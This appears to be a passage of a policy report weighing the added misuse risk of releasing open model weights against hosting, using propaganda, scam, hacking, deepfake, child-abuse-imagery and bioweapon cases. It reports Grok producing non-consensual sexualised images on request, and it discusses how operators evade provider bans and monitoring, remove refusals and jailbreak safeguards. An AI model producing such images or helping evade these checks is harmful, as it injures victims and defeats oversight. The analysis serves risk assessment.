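| Eight rented processors for two weeks | A large open-weight model | $12,800 |

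The two 81-minute estimates assume that the machines generate 1,000 tokens a second by working on many posts at once. Real speeds depend on the model and the software. An API customer pays only for tokens, but someone who rents processors pays for them even when they are idle, so self-hosting a large model can easily cost more than using a closed one. A small model doesn't need rented processors. The campaign requires only about four tokens a second if it is spread over two weeks, and Puri found that ordinary consumer hardware can handle nearly all of the campaigns he studied.

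Small models may also be good enough for political persuasion. Puri cites an experiment in which open-weight models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more persuasive than a human control group and about as persuasive as many larger models.

But every API price in the table is low compared with the cost of labour. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) uses reported wages and quotas at Russian propaganda outfits to estimate that a human-written post costs about $0.44. At that rate, 65,000 posts cost $28,600. Switching to GPT-6 Astra would save about 98% of that, and switching from it to a small private model would save most of the remaining 2%.

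The campaign may still need people to check the posts. If they can check posts six times as fast as they could write them, the midpoint of Musser's range, checking costs about $4,800, far more than any of the API bills. A propagandist might therefore do better to pay for a closed model that makes fewer mistakes than to save a few hundred dollars on a worse one.

### Price gaps between different models

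Hacking agents use far more tokens than social media posts do. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested models on a simulated company network, where each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, nearly three times as many as the whole Brexit campaign in the example. A run that long cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A thousand runs would cost about $85,000 with either Claude model and $1,190 with V4-Pro.

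This large difference is weak evidence of the effect of releasing weights, because both figures are advertised prices for the developers' own hosted services. DeepSeek could have charged the same for V4-Pro if it had kept the weights private, and Anthropic would not have to cut its prices if it published the weights of Opus. The models also differ in ability. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not among the best closed models at hacking.

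Prices vary just as much among closed models. In *CLASHarness*, which tests models on computer tasks, the cost per solved task ranged from $0.72 for GPT-5.6 Luna to $39.54 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Both models are closed, so openness cannot explain that 55-fold gap.

Publishing a model's weights could lower its price by letting other companies compete to host it. Measuring this effect would require comparing the same model's price with and without public weights. There is no sign of the effect so far with Kimi K3, which costs the same on Moonshot's own service and on OpenRouter. But its weights are public in both cases, so Moonshot might have charged more if it had kept them private.

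### Monitoring when there is an alternative

Musser also modelled how much monitoring can hinder a propagandist. In the model, a provider has some chance of noticing the misuse each time the propagandist generates a post. When it does, it closes the account, and someone spends half an hour to two hours setting up another. If these interruptions cost too much, the propagandist switches to an open-weight model or to human writers.

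The propagandist keeps using the closed model as long as

chance of a ban per post × cost of a ban < cost of generating and checking a post × (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / *p*₂

where *p*₁ is the share of the closed model's posts that are good enough to use, and *p*₂ is the share for the open one. The right-hand side is the extra cost of sorting through the open model's failures. If the open model is much worse, people will put up with many bans before they switch.

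With no open-weight alternative, monitoring could add at most $1 million to $3.5 million to a propagandist's costs for a campaign of ten million posts, depending on the quality of the closed model. If an open model performed 90% as well, that maximum would fall below $250,000, because the propagandist would switch to the open model if monitoring added more.

The model is the same whether hosted or downloaded, so *p*₁ equals *p*₂ and the right-hand side is zero. Any monitoring of the hosted version then makes the downloaded version cheaper to use, apart from its setup cost. For large campaigns, publishing the weights would therefore remove nearly all of the cost that monitoring imposes.

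Set-up costs matter more to small campaigns. Musser estimates that if preparing an open model costs $600 and the closed provider has a 0.1% chance of noticing each post, the open model becomes cheaper at around 130,000 posts (plausible range 38,000 to 420,000). The Brexit campaign was half that size, so its operators might have preferred the closed service even though they would lose dozens of accounts. The threshold has probably fallen since 2023, because people can now download models that don't refuse requests instead of preparing their own.

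These figures depend on low Russian wages and on bans that are cheap to evade. If a provider demanded proof of identity, each ban would cost operators much more and give them a stronger reason to switch to open weights. Musser also suspects that propagandists may keep using a convenient tool even when another would save them money.

### A propaganda network that used both

The Russian propaganda network CopyCop grew out of DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 23,000 of the site's articles from 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied stories from other outlets almost word for word. It then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them with a political slant. After the change, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day and covered more topics, and readers in a survey experiment found the rewritten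 articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. A closed service had helped the operators expand, and they were still publishing when the data ended in late November.

The network later moved to its own machines. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts more than 300 websites that the network set up in 2025 and concludes that it was probably writing articles with versions of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 modified to remove refusals. According to the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, helped pay for the server and the apartment that housed it. The Treasury says the group built the server to avoid foreign hosting companies that would block its activity.

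Saving money was probably not the main reason. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets* reports that CopyCop published over 19,000 articles a month. If each article takes 1,500 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, using Claude Opus 4.6 would cost about $620 a month at 2026 prices, which a military intelligence agency can afford. John Mark Dougan, the American in Moscow who very likely runs the sites, complained instead that Western models were biased against Russia.

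Self-hosting also had drawbacks. Some articles still contained the model's offers to rewrite the source or mentions of the date its training data ended. The operators seem to have had trouble getting output in the format their software required. Recorded Future thinks removing the refusals may have made the models worse at following instructions.

Without public weights as good as Llama 3's, CopyCop could have kept opening accounts with closed providers or gone back to copying articles. The public weights probably protected it from interruption more than they increased its output. That protection still matters, because a ban or a provider's warning can expose an entire operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described how an investigation into a few ChatGPT accounts led to a fake research institute with a website, social media accounts and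 a made-up index of national sovereignty.

### Closed services in other campaigns

Scammers also run large operations on closed models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably based in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT and OpenAI's API to target men in Indonesia. Paid advertisements sent the men to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. Human workers then took over, using ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed for ever larger payments. The scammers' messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, although OpenAI could not confirm this. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already reported another Cambodian scam and comment spam that apparently came from the Philippines.

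Other groups divide the work between models. In one case that WPTV reports, Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to adjust a phishing system that would run on DeepSeek. In another, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without it. OpenAI says the wider programme involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run models.

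We can't tell from this evidence which kind of model such operations use more often. OpenAI can see what happens on its own services, but an operation that runs everything privately is discovered only through its mistakes or by outside investigators.

### Servers left open to strangers

Some people can use open-weight models privately without paying for hardware, by using other people's exposed servers. Ollama is a popular program for running models on one's own computer. By default, only that computer can reach it, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days.

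Many of the servers appeared only briefly, and more than a third appeared just once. About 23,000 that were often online accounted for most of the activity. Around 5,000 had strong capabilities and an average uptime of 87%. Most ran fairly small models, commonly with 8 to 14 billion parameters, which are large enough to write spam. Nearly half of all the servers could also let the model use other software, so a stranger might be able to do more than generate text.

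A stranger who finds such a server can generate messages for free, usually without being monitored, while its owner pays for the electricity. Many of the servers are on home internet connections, which websites tend to trust, so an attacker may also be able to use them to disguise the source of other malicious traffic. SentinelLABS found at least 201 servers with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety rules.

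The scan found servers that criminals could use, but SentinelLABS doesn't say how many they had used for spam or fraud. Free computing also saves little for a campaign that could rent a processor for $6. Its main attraction is probably anonymity, since even a cloud company that rents out processors has its customers' payment details.

People who use stolen API keys also make someone else pay, but a provider can cancel the keys. No single company can shut down 175,000 servers, and SentinelLABS could not identify what kind of network nearly a fifth of them were on.

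### What limits these operations

A propagandist with a million posts still has to get people to read them. OpenAI found that some AI-written posts from a Russian operation received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. The posting account's popularity seemed to matter most. In the Indonesian romance scam, paid advertisements seem to have brought in the victims.

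CopyCop is a similar case. Of 35 new websites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own false stories or appeared on social media. The other 29 republished rewritten news, apparently to build a supply of credible-looking sites. Sympathetic influencers spread the false stories, and Recorded Future notes that CopyCop's stories regularly reach several platforms even though another Russian network, Portal Kombat, probably publishes more. OpenAI checked 36 of the fake research institute's articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, so the institute hardly needed AI to produce them.

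Musser observes that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing its posts. At a hypothetical but modest price of $1 each, the 13,000 accounts in the Brexit campaign would cost $13,000, and replacing GPT-6 Astra with a small private model would cut the total budget by about 4%. Some research that Musser cites suggests that posts have little effect on political attitudes even when they reach people. According to WPTV, Michael Flossman of OpenAI told reporters that the cases the company disrupted showed "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities".

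AI may loosen some of these limits. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage activity across several social media platforms. If a model can run fake accounts as well as write for them, cheap private use becomes more valuable. The platforms could still look for the fake accounts, even when no model provider could see who controlled them.

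Writing text is also a larger part of the work in frauds that depend on long conversations. In *Victim as a Service*, an open-weight model posed as potential victims and chatted with scammers. Running it with 37 invented personas cost the researchers $72.61 a month. A scammer who automated the other side might pay a similar amount, or perhaps eight to ten times as much at Claude Opus 4.6's prices. An operation that takes in thousands of dollars a day could afford either. The scammer would gain more from the lack of monitoring than from the lower price, because a ban from a hosted service can interrupt hundreds of conversations at once.

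Automated hacking doesn't depend on persuading an audience, so more computing can lead more directly to more harm. Such hacking is also harder to hide on a hosted service. A hundred of the UK AI Security Institute's full-length runs would use 10 billion tokens, which even a large business might have trouble explaining. An attacker with the weights could do the same work unobserved but would need enough hardware. Renting eight high-end processors for two weeks costs about as much as 150 runs at Opus prices, so private use would save money only if the processors could complete more than 150 runs in that time, or about one every two and a quarter hours.

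## Separating openness from capability lag and developer effort

Safety comparisons often set one company's open-weight model against another company's closed one. These models may also differ in capability and in how much safety work their developers did, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of releasing weights. Measuring the added risk requires comparing the same model with and without public weights.

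### What SaferAI's test compared

In 2026, SaferAI tested Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on offensive hacking and on "dual-use" biology, which can be used to develop medicines or weapons. According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Opus 4.7 in ability and refused none of the tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark.

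A model's own refusals come from training, and a developer can train an open-weight model to refuse just as it can a closed one, so this contrast need not be an effect of publishing weights. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, ran the downloaded weights on its own servers with the refusal training intact. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests that had a plainly malicious purpose, even when CAISI added a public jailbreak. It never refused when given ten tasks that involved building attacks on software, with no malicious purpose stated.

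GLM-5.2 had safeguards, but they covered criminal-sounding requests better than requests that could help either an attacker or a defender. In biology, it answered sensitive questions more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested. Those Chinese models are also open-weight, so openness can't explain the difference between them and GLM-5.2. The hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest that closed developers also vary in how much effort they put into safeguards.

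Openness explains part of the contrast with Claude. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, including any classifiers their developers had added. Z.ai can't impose classifiers on people who run GLM-5.2 themselves, and those users could remove the model's refusals even if they were as firm as Claude's. Openness therefore limits what safety work can achieve, but GLM-5.2's failure to refuse anything in SaferAI's test was probably due more to how Z.ai trained it.

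Comparing one developer's open model with another's hosted model can give a misleading estimate of the risk added by releasing weights. Suppose a careful developer hosts a strong model that would lead to 100 extra successful attacks a year without safeguards, and its safeguards prevent 90 of them, leaving 10. A less careful developer has published the weights of a weaker model, which leads to 60 extra attacks a year. The comparison suggests that openness adds 50 attacks a year. But publishing the strong model's weights would add 90, because the safeguards would no longer prevent them. If the less careful developer's safeguards would have prevented 6 of the 60 attacks under hosting, publishing the weaker model's weights added only those 6.

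A developer's effort can also change from one model to the next. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, but it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to finish safety evaluations and security hardening, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. GLM-5.3's safeguards were still weak. Anthropic's researchers got past them with simple bypasses that would also have been possible on a hosted model. The same bypasses failed against Claude, so the weakness is mostly due to Z.ai's level of effort. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200. More effort from Z.ai might raise that price, but it couldn't stop people from trying to remove the safeguards on their own machines.

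### How far open models trail

The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The lower end of the 2026 estimate comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. The easiest require some technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest normally require an expert with at least ten years' experience. Models got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which came out in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier.

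The upper end comes from "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. The institute considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

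The institute made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated their capabilities slightly. It also warns against applying these figures to other subjects, so they are not a reliable estimate of the lag in biology.

In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored as well on an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives shorter average lags for general ability, about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

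The website *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses general benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis. For each leading open-weight model, it finds the earliest closed model with the same score and counts the months between them. By this method, the lag peaked at almost ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and has since fallen to about 2–3.5 months.

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the tests themselves, as the results for a single model show.

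| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks, UK AI Security Institute | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Hacking ability, CAISI | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall ability, CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated company network, UK AI Security Institute | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

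Long tasks seem to be harder for open models than short ones. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages of an attack but didn't finish any of the firm's multi-stage scenarios. Its successor, GLM-5.3, finished 3 of 13 such scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

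Some general tests have also become so easy that the leading models score about the same. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a set of graduate-level science questions and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. On the hacking test ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%. An average that weights the science questions heavily will make the two models look closer in hacking ability than they are.

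The measured lag also depends on whether a test is public, because developers can train a model on public questions. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of about 8 to 10 months on private ones and 4 to 6 months on public ones. CAISI found a similar pattern in programming, where GLM-5.2 was only about 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on a well-known public test but scored 41.7% to GPT-5.5's 78.0% on CAISI's private test. The two tests measure different skills, so training on public questions may not fully explain why the gap was larger on the private one.

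The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests another reason open models might trail further in hacking than in general ability. If Chinese developers train their models on Claude's answers, they will get few answers about advanced hacking, because Anthropic's classifiers block such requests. This is plausible but speculative. GLM-5.3's quick gains in hacking, which Z.ai attributes to further training, suggest that such a gap may not last. CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 show the opposite pattern, with a longer lag in overall ability than in hacking.

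Measuring the lag in months can also exaggerate small differences in capability. Closed models improve in jumps, and the UK AI Security Institute saw some of the largest in April 2026, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. An open model that falls just short of such a jump is matched with the closed models that came before it. In Anthropic's tests, according to Vonk, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56. GLM-5.3, announced in August, is four months behind if those scores count as a match, but the lag is longer if a match requires an equal score, because GLM-5.3 must then be compared with an earlier model.

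The length of the lag also depends on which closed models count. If the strongest closed model is available only to vetted customers, including it makes the lag longer.

### Kimi K3 in the British and American tests

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. The model scored 32% on ExploitBench, while GLM-5.2 scored 24% and the leading American models averaged 76%. On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models averaged 28.5.

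Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so six and seven times. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. A real network would be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for these tests. That was the right choice for measuring ability, but the public can't use those versions. The scores of 76% and 28.5 steps therefore better indicate what people could do if the American companies published their weights than what customers can do now. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so its scores are close to the performance its users got.

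An attacker choosing a model in July therefore faced a different comparison from the one in the institutes' charts. The American models were much stronger, but their public versions had safeguards that might block the work. Kimi K3 was weaker but would do the work. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI likewise distinguishes the most capable models from those that pose the most risk.

### What a six-month lag gives defenders

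The added risk is the difference in risk between releasing a model's weights and hosting the same model, so it does not include the capability lag between different models. But the lag limits how long keeping one model closed can help, because attackers can eventually use comparable weights released by another developer. The lag also gives defenders time to repair their systems with the best closed models before attackers have a comparable model without safeguards.

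The clearest recent example is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to trusted defenders. By late September, Fasano and colleagues had concluded that GLM-5.3 was similarly strong at building complete attacks on its own. The head start lasted between four and five months, including the two weeks when Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights.

Uren (2026) had argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that it was no longer possible to keep such abilities from malicious actors. Open models were heading that way but had not yet caught up. CAISI's ExploitBench score for Mythos Preview was 57.2%, more than two and a half times that of GLM-5.2, the best open model at the time. Restricting Mythos Preview still helped defenders for about two months.

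Suppose a hacking model would cause $10 million of damage a month if its weights were public and $2 million if people could only use it through a well-guarded service. The added risk of release is $8 million a month. If a rival will publish equally capable weights in six months, keeping the model closed until then prevents $48 million of damage (6 × $8 million). After that, keeping it closed prevents no further damage because attackers can use the rival's model.

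What happens later depends on the defenders. Suppose they can repair enough systems in six months to cut the damage from unrestricted copies from $10 million a month to $4 million. The damage over 18 months would then be:

| Developer's choice | Defenders make the repairs | Defenders do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights at once | $108 million | $180 million |
| Offer only hosted access | $60 million | $132 million |

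Keeping the model closed prevents $48 million in damage whether or not defenders make the repairs, and the repairs prevent $72 million whether or not the model is closed. With these figures, a closed model without repairs leads to more damage than public weights with repairs. The table uses the same repair speed for both kinds of release, which may be wrong, because public weights would let more defenders take part and a closed model would let them work under less pressure.

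Defenders without access to the stronger closed model lose much of the benefit of the head start, because they can install repairs that others have made but can't use the model to search their own software. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, complains that Mythos was closed to most defenders while attackers could run a nearly comparable open model out of sight, though "nearly comparable" overstates GLM-5.2's capability.

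A security fix also protects people only once it reaches their computers. In an October 2026 study listed by Epoch AI, researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after the fixes were published but before users received them. They did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A published fix can show attackers where the flaw was, so a hospital that takes months to install updates may be worse off for a while after the fix comes out.

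The window may be longer for attacks run entirely on the attacker's own hardware. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer processors matched the frontier within a year. An attacker who can't rent or buy powerful machines has to wait for one of these smaller models, while a well-funded group can use the largest open models as soon as they come out.

### Why a short lag is not evidence of a small added risk

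A model's short lead over open models limits how long the added risk from publishing it lasts, but not how large that risk is in the meantime. A developer therefore can't show that publishing its best model matters little by pointing out that open models are only three months behind. In the hacking example, release adds $8 million a month whether rivals catch up in six months or three. If it added $800 million a month, a one-month head start would add far more than six months at the lower figure. And if someone used the weights to start a pandemic in that month, people would keep dying after a rival published an equal model.

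Models released a few months apart can also differ greatly in ability. The average lag of four months that Epoch AI found in early 2026 corresponded to 8 points on its general index, which Epoch AI compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the next improvement of that size lets a model help with an attack that was previously out of reach, publishing the leading model's weights would add much more risk than publishing those of the model just behind it.

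The lag is short partly because companies keep publishing strong models. If four developers have equally dangerous models and each expects another to publish within two months, each can truthfully say that its own release would bring the harm forward by only two months. But if all four act on that reasoning, the weights become public, when they might have stayed private for much longer if all four had waited.

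As the lag shrinks, a leading developer can prevent less harm by keeping its own model closed, but the models that anyone can download become more dangerous. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worries about the second effect in *Import AI 465*. He thinks most AI policy relies on a few companies controlling access to the strongest models, and that publishing models as capable as Kimi K3 removes that control. He also suspects that Moonshot tuned Kimi K3 to do well on benchmarks. If so, the real lag is longer than the general scores suggest, and defenders have somewhat more time.

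## How the difference varies with the kind of harm

A lag of a few months between open and closed models matters only for harms that need a very capable model. For several years, downloadable image models have been good enough to make sexual images of children, so keeping the newest one closed does little to stop offenders who already have an older one. Helping an amateur start a pandemic would take a far more capable model, perhaps one that nobody has published yet.

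The added risk also depends on whether the task needs fine-tuning, whether a provider can recognise a harmful request, how many attempts an attacker needs, and whether anyone can repair the damage. The same release could therefore greatly increase the risk of one kind of harm and barely change the risk of another.

### Sexual images of children

The clearest evidence that offenders prefer open models concerns child sexual abuse imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open-source models "the tool of choice" for making it. The foundation, a British charity that finds such material and works to remove it, explains that these models run on the offender's own machine, accept any request and have no meaningful moderation.

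Its analysts have also seen offenders on dark web forums warn each other against hosted models such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because the provider might keep records that identify them. Some forums ban users who try to use them. This is unusually direct evidence that monitoring deters people, since the offenders themselves give it as their reason. But it comes from communities that care a lot about anonymity, and other offenders are less careful. According to Indicator, the foundation reported that people had used Grok's own app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

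Unreviewed fine-tuning matters here because it lets offenders make images of particular children. They share small add-on files that change what an existing model can generate, and they can make these files on an ordinary home computer. In December 2025, the foundation's analysts found 202 modified models on a single dark web forum. Some reproduced the likenesses of child actors, and others those of known abuse victims.

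The foundation calls one of these victims Olivia. Someone she trusted abused her between the ages of three and eight, and photographs of the abuse spread widely online. She is now in her twenties, and the foundation has found free models that offenders trained on those photographs. A hosted provider could have rejected the training pictures, blocked the output or deleted the modified model. Nobody has that control over modified models that circulate among people who already have the base model's weights.

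In 2025 the foundation assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. About 4,600 were still images and 3,443 were videos, up from 13 videos the year before. It assessed another 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, according to bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026).

These figures depend partly on where the analysts looked. They leave out files that offenders share privately, and images so realistic that analysts record them as photographs. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports that open video models became much more widely available in 2025. That fits the jump in videos, but the totals don't separate material made with open models from material made with closed ones, so they can't show how much of the increase was caused by the wider availability of open models.

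A provider can block sexual images of children more strictly than almost anything else, because a filter that stops all of them barely affects legitimate customers. A request may also be evidence of a crime, which helps to explain why users of the forums fear records. The difference in risk between a well-guarded service and downloadable weights is therefore probably larger for this harm than for most. Developers can no longer do much to reduce the harm from still images, because nobody can recall the models already in circulation. But publishing the weights of a video model much better than any now available would still add to the harm.

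### Sexual images of real adults

Consent is harder for a provider to check. Software can't tell from a photograph whether the woman in it agreed to be edited into a bikini, so a provider that wants to stop abuse has to refuse some harmless requests too. Refusing them is usually acceptable, because few people have a pressing need to edit somebody else's photograph this way.

People who want such images can also find open models made for the purpose. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models that reproduce the likeness of an identifiable person, mostly on the sharing site Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, and 96% of the models targeted women. Many of the models were advertised for sexual use, though some users may have wanted them for other purposes.

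Yet Grok, a hosted service, produced a very large number of such images in early 2026. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok's public account there to undress women and children in photographs. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that the account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. For comparison, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

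Estimates of how many of the Grok images were sexual vary with the definition:

- Conger and her colleagues at the New York Times put the share at no less than 41%, or 1.8 million images, counting only sexualised images of women.
- AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined over 20,000 images and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them. Women made up 81% of those people, so about 43% of the images showed women in minimal clothing, which is close to the New York Times figure.
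- The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the share at 65%, or just over three million images of men, women or children.

The last group also estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 sexualised images of children, based on 101 in a random sample of 20,000. Its definition included people in underwear or swimwear, so many of them may not meet a legal definition of abuse. Comparing this estimate with the 6,310 that the Internet Watch Foundation assessed against the law therefore doesn't show that hosted services produce more child abuse imagery than open models do.

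Grok's main advantage over open models was convenience. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, explain that making and spreading a sexualized image of someone used to take four steps: finding a capable tool, getting a photograph of the target, generating the picture and posting it. On X, users could do all four with a single public reply. Most people who wrote those replies would probably never have installed an image model.

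xAI could also restrict the service once the outcry began. On 8 January X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. The following week xAI blocked all X users from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis, though it still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and the limits did not cover its separate app and website.

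In mid-January, nine Reuters reporters privately asked Grok for sexualised edits of their own photographs. According to dev.ua, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests, including 31 made after a warning that the person in the picture was vulnerable. Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images* reports that Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests in a later round, while systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests.

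Fontana and colleagues sampled Grok's public conversations between 19 February and 27 March. They estimate that about 3% of the conversations in which Grok made an image led to a sexualised picture of a real person without consent. This is much lower than 65%, partly because they used a narrower definition, counting a conversation only if the user explicitly asked for such a picture and Grok complied. Nearly a quarter of the targets they identified were private individuals.

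The added risk of publishing the weights of Grok's image model would have grown within two weeks. In the first days of January, the hosted service blocked so little that downloading the model would have given abusers almost nothing new except privacy. By the middle of the month, downloading it would also have let them avoid the new limits on X, because xAI could not have applied those limits to downloaded copies.

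The refusals by other companies' systems suggest that the flood had more to do with xAI's choices than with hosting itself. Tech Policy Press' *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that, according to internal documents, Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

Governments also had a company they could pressure. Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the US began investigations within weeks, and the European Commission opened one too. With open models, governments have to pursue individual users and the sites that share the files, which is slower. Fontana and colleagues cite a study which found that a new US law had not suppressed activity on three forums for making these images.

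### Biological weapons

Sexual images made with a model harm victims one at a time, even when there are millions of images, but one biological attack could do more harm than all other misuse of the model. Suppose a hosted model creates a 0.1% chance each year that someone uses it to start a pandemic that kills ten million people, and publishing the weights would raise that chance to 0.2%. Publication would then add 10,000 expected deaths a year, even though almost every year would pass without such a pandemic.

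Ten years without an attack would also be very little evidence of who was right, since that would happen 99% of the time at the lower risk and 98% of the time at the higher one. These figures are invented, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the real ones. If publication raised the yearly chance of an attack by a hundredth as much, it would add 100 expected deaths a year instead of 10,000. People who agree about everything else can therefore disagree widely about the added risk.

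Because one success might be enough, it matters which people a safeguard stops. In the earlier jailbreak example, hosted safeguards blocked 980 of 1,000 people who wanted to misuse a model. Blocking them would do little to reduce the risk if only the other 20 had the skill to build a weapon. Hosted safeguards help most if some people, perhaps trained biologists with no interest in computers, could succeed in the laboratory with a model's advice but couldn't get that advice past the classifiers.

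A provider can also monitor a project over time. Making a weapon involves many steps and probably months of laboratory work, so someone who depends on a hosted model has to keep using it. A provider with a 1% chance of noticing something wrong in each session would have about a 95% chance of noticing at least once in 300 sessions. The real figure would be lower, because a person who hides their purpose well in one session will probably do so in the next.

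Anthropic's five published cases give mixed evidence on whether a provider will notice harmful projects on its hosted service. The company found all five, but its classifiers had largely let three of them through. A provider cannot notice a project that uses a private copy, though other people might, such as a colleague or a company that receives an order for synthetic DNA.

Quotas matter much less for a weapons project, because a few hundred good answers could be enough and an ordinary subscription allows that many. The user is more likely to struggle in the laboratory, where a failed experiment can set the work back by weeks. Fine-tuning may not matter much either if a general model can already answer questions on the subject, beyond the small amount needed to remove its refusals. OpenAI tested how much more fine-tuning could add to gpt-oss.

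### A genome model with the viruses left out

Some biological models work with data such as DNA sequences instead of words. One is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, published with open weights in 2025. It learned from DNA sequences and can predict or generate new ones. It wasn't trained to refuse requests, so users have no such safeguard to remove. As a precaution, its developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants, so that it would work poorly with them.

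Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tested whether fine-tuning could restore what the developers had left out. After fine-tuning on sequences from 110 viruses that infect people, the model predicted the sequences of other such viruses better than both the original model and a version tuned on viruses that infect bacteria. On a test about mutations in the Covid-19 virus, which was not in the fine-tuning data, it scored 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Fine-tuning had clearly restored some ability, but a model that scores so close to guessing is far from a dependable design tool.

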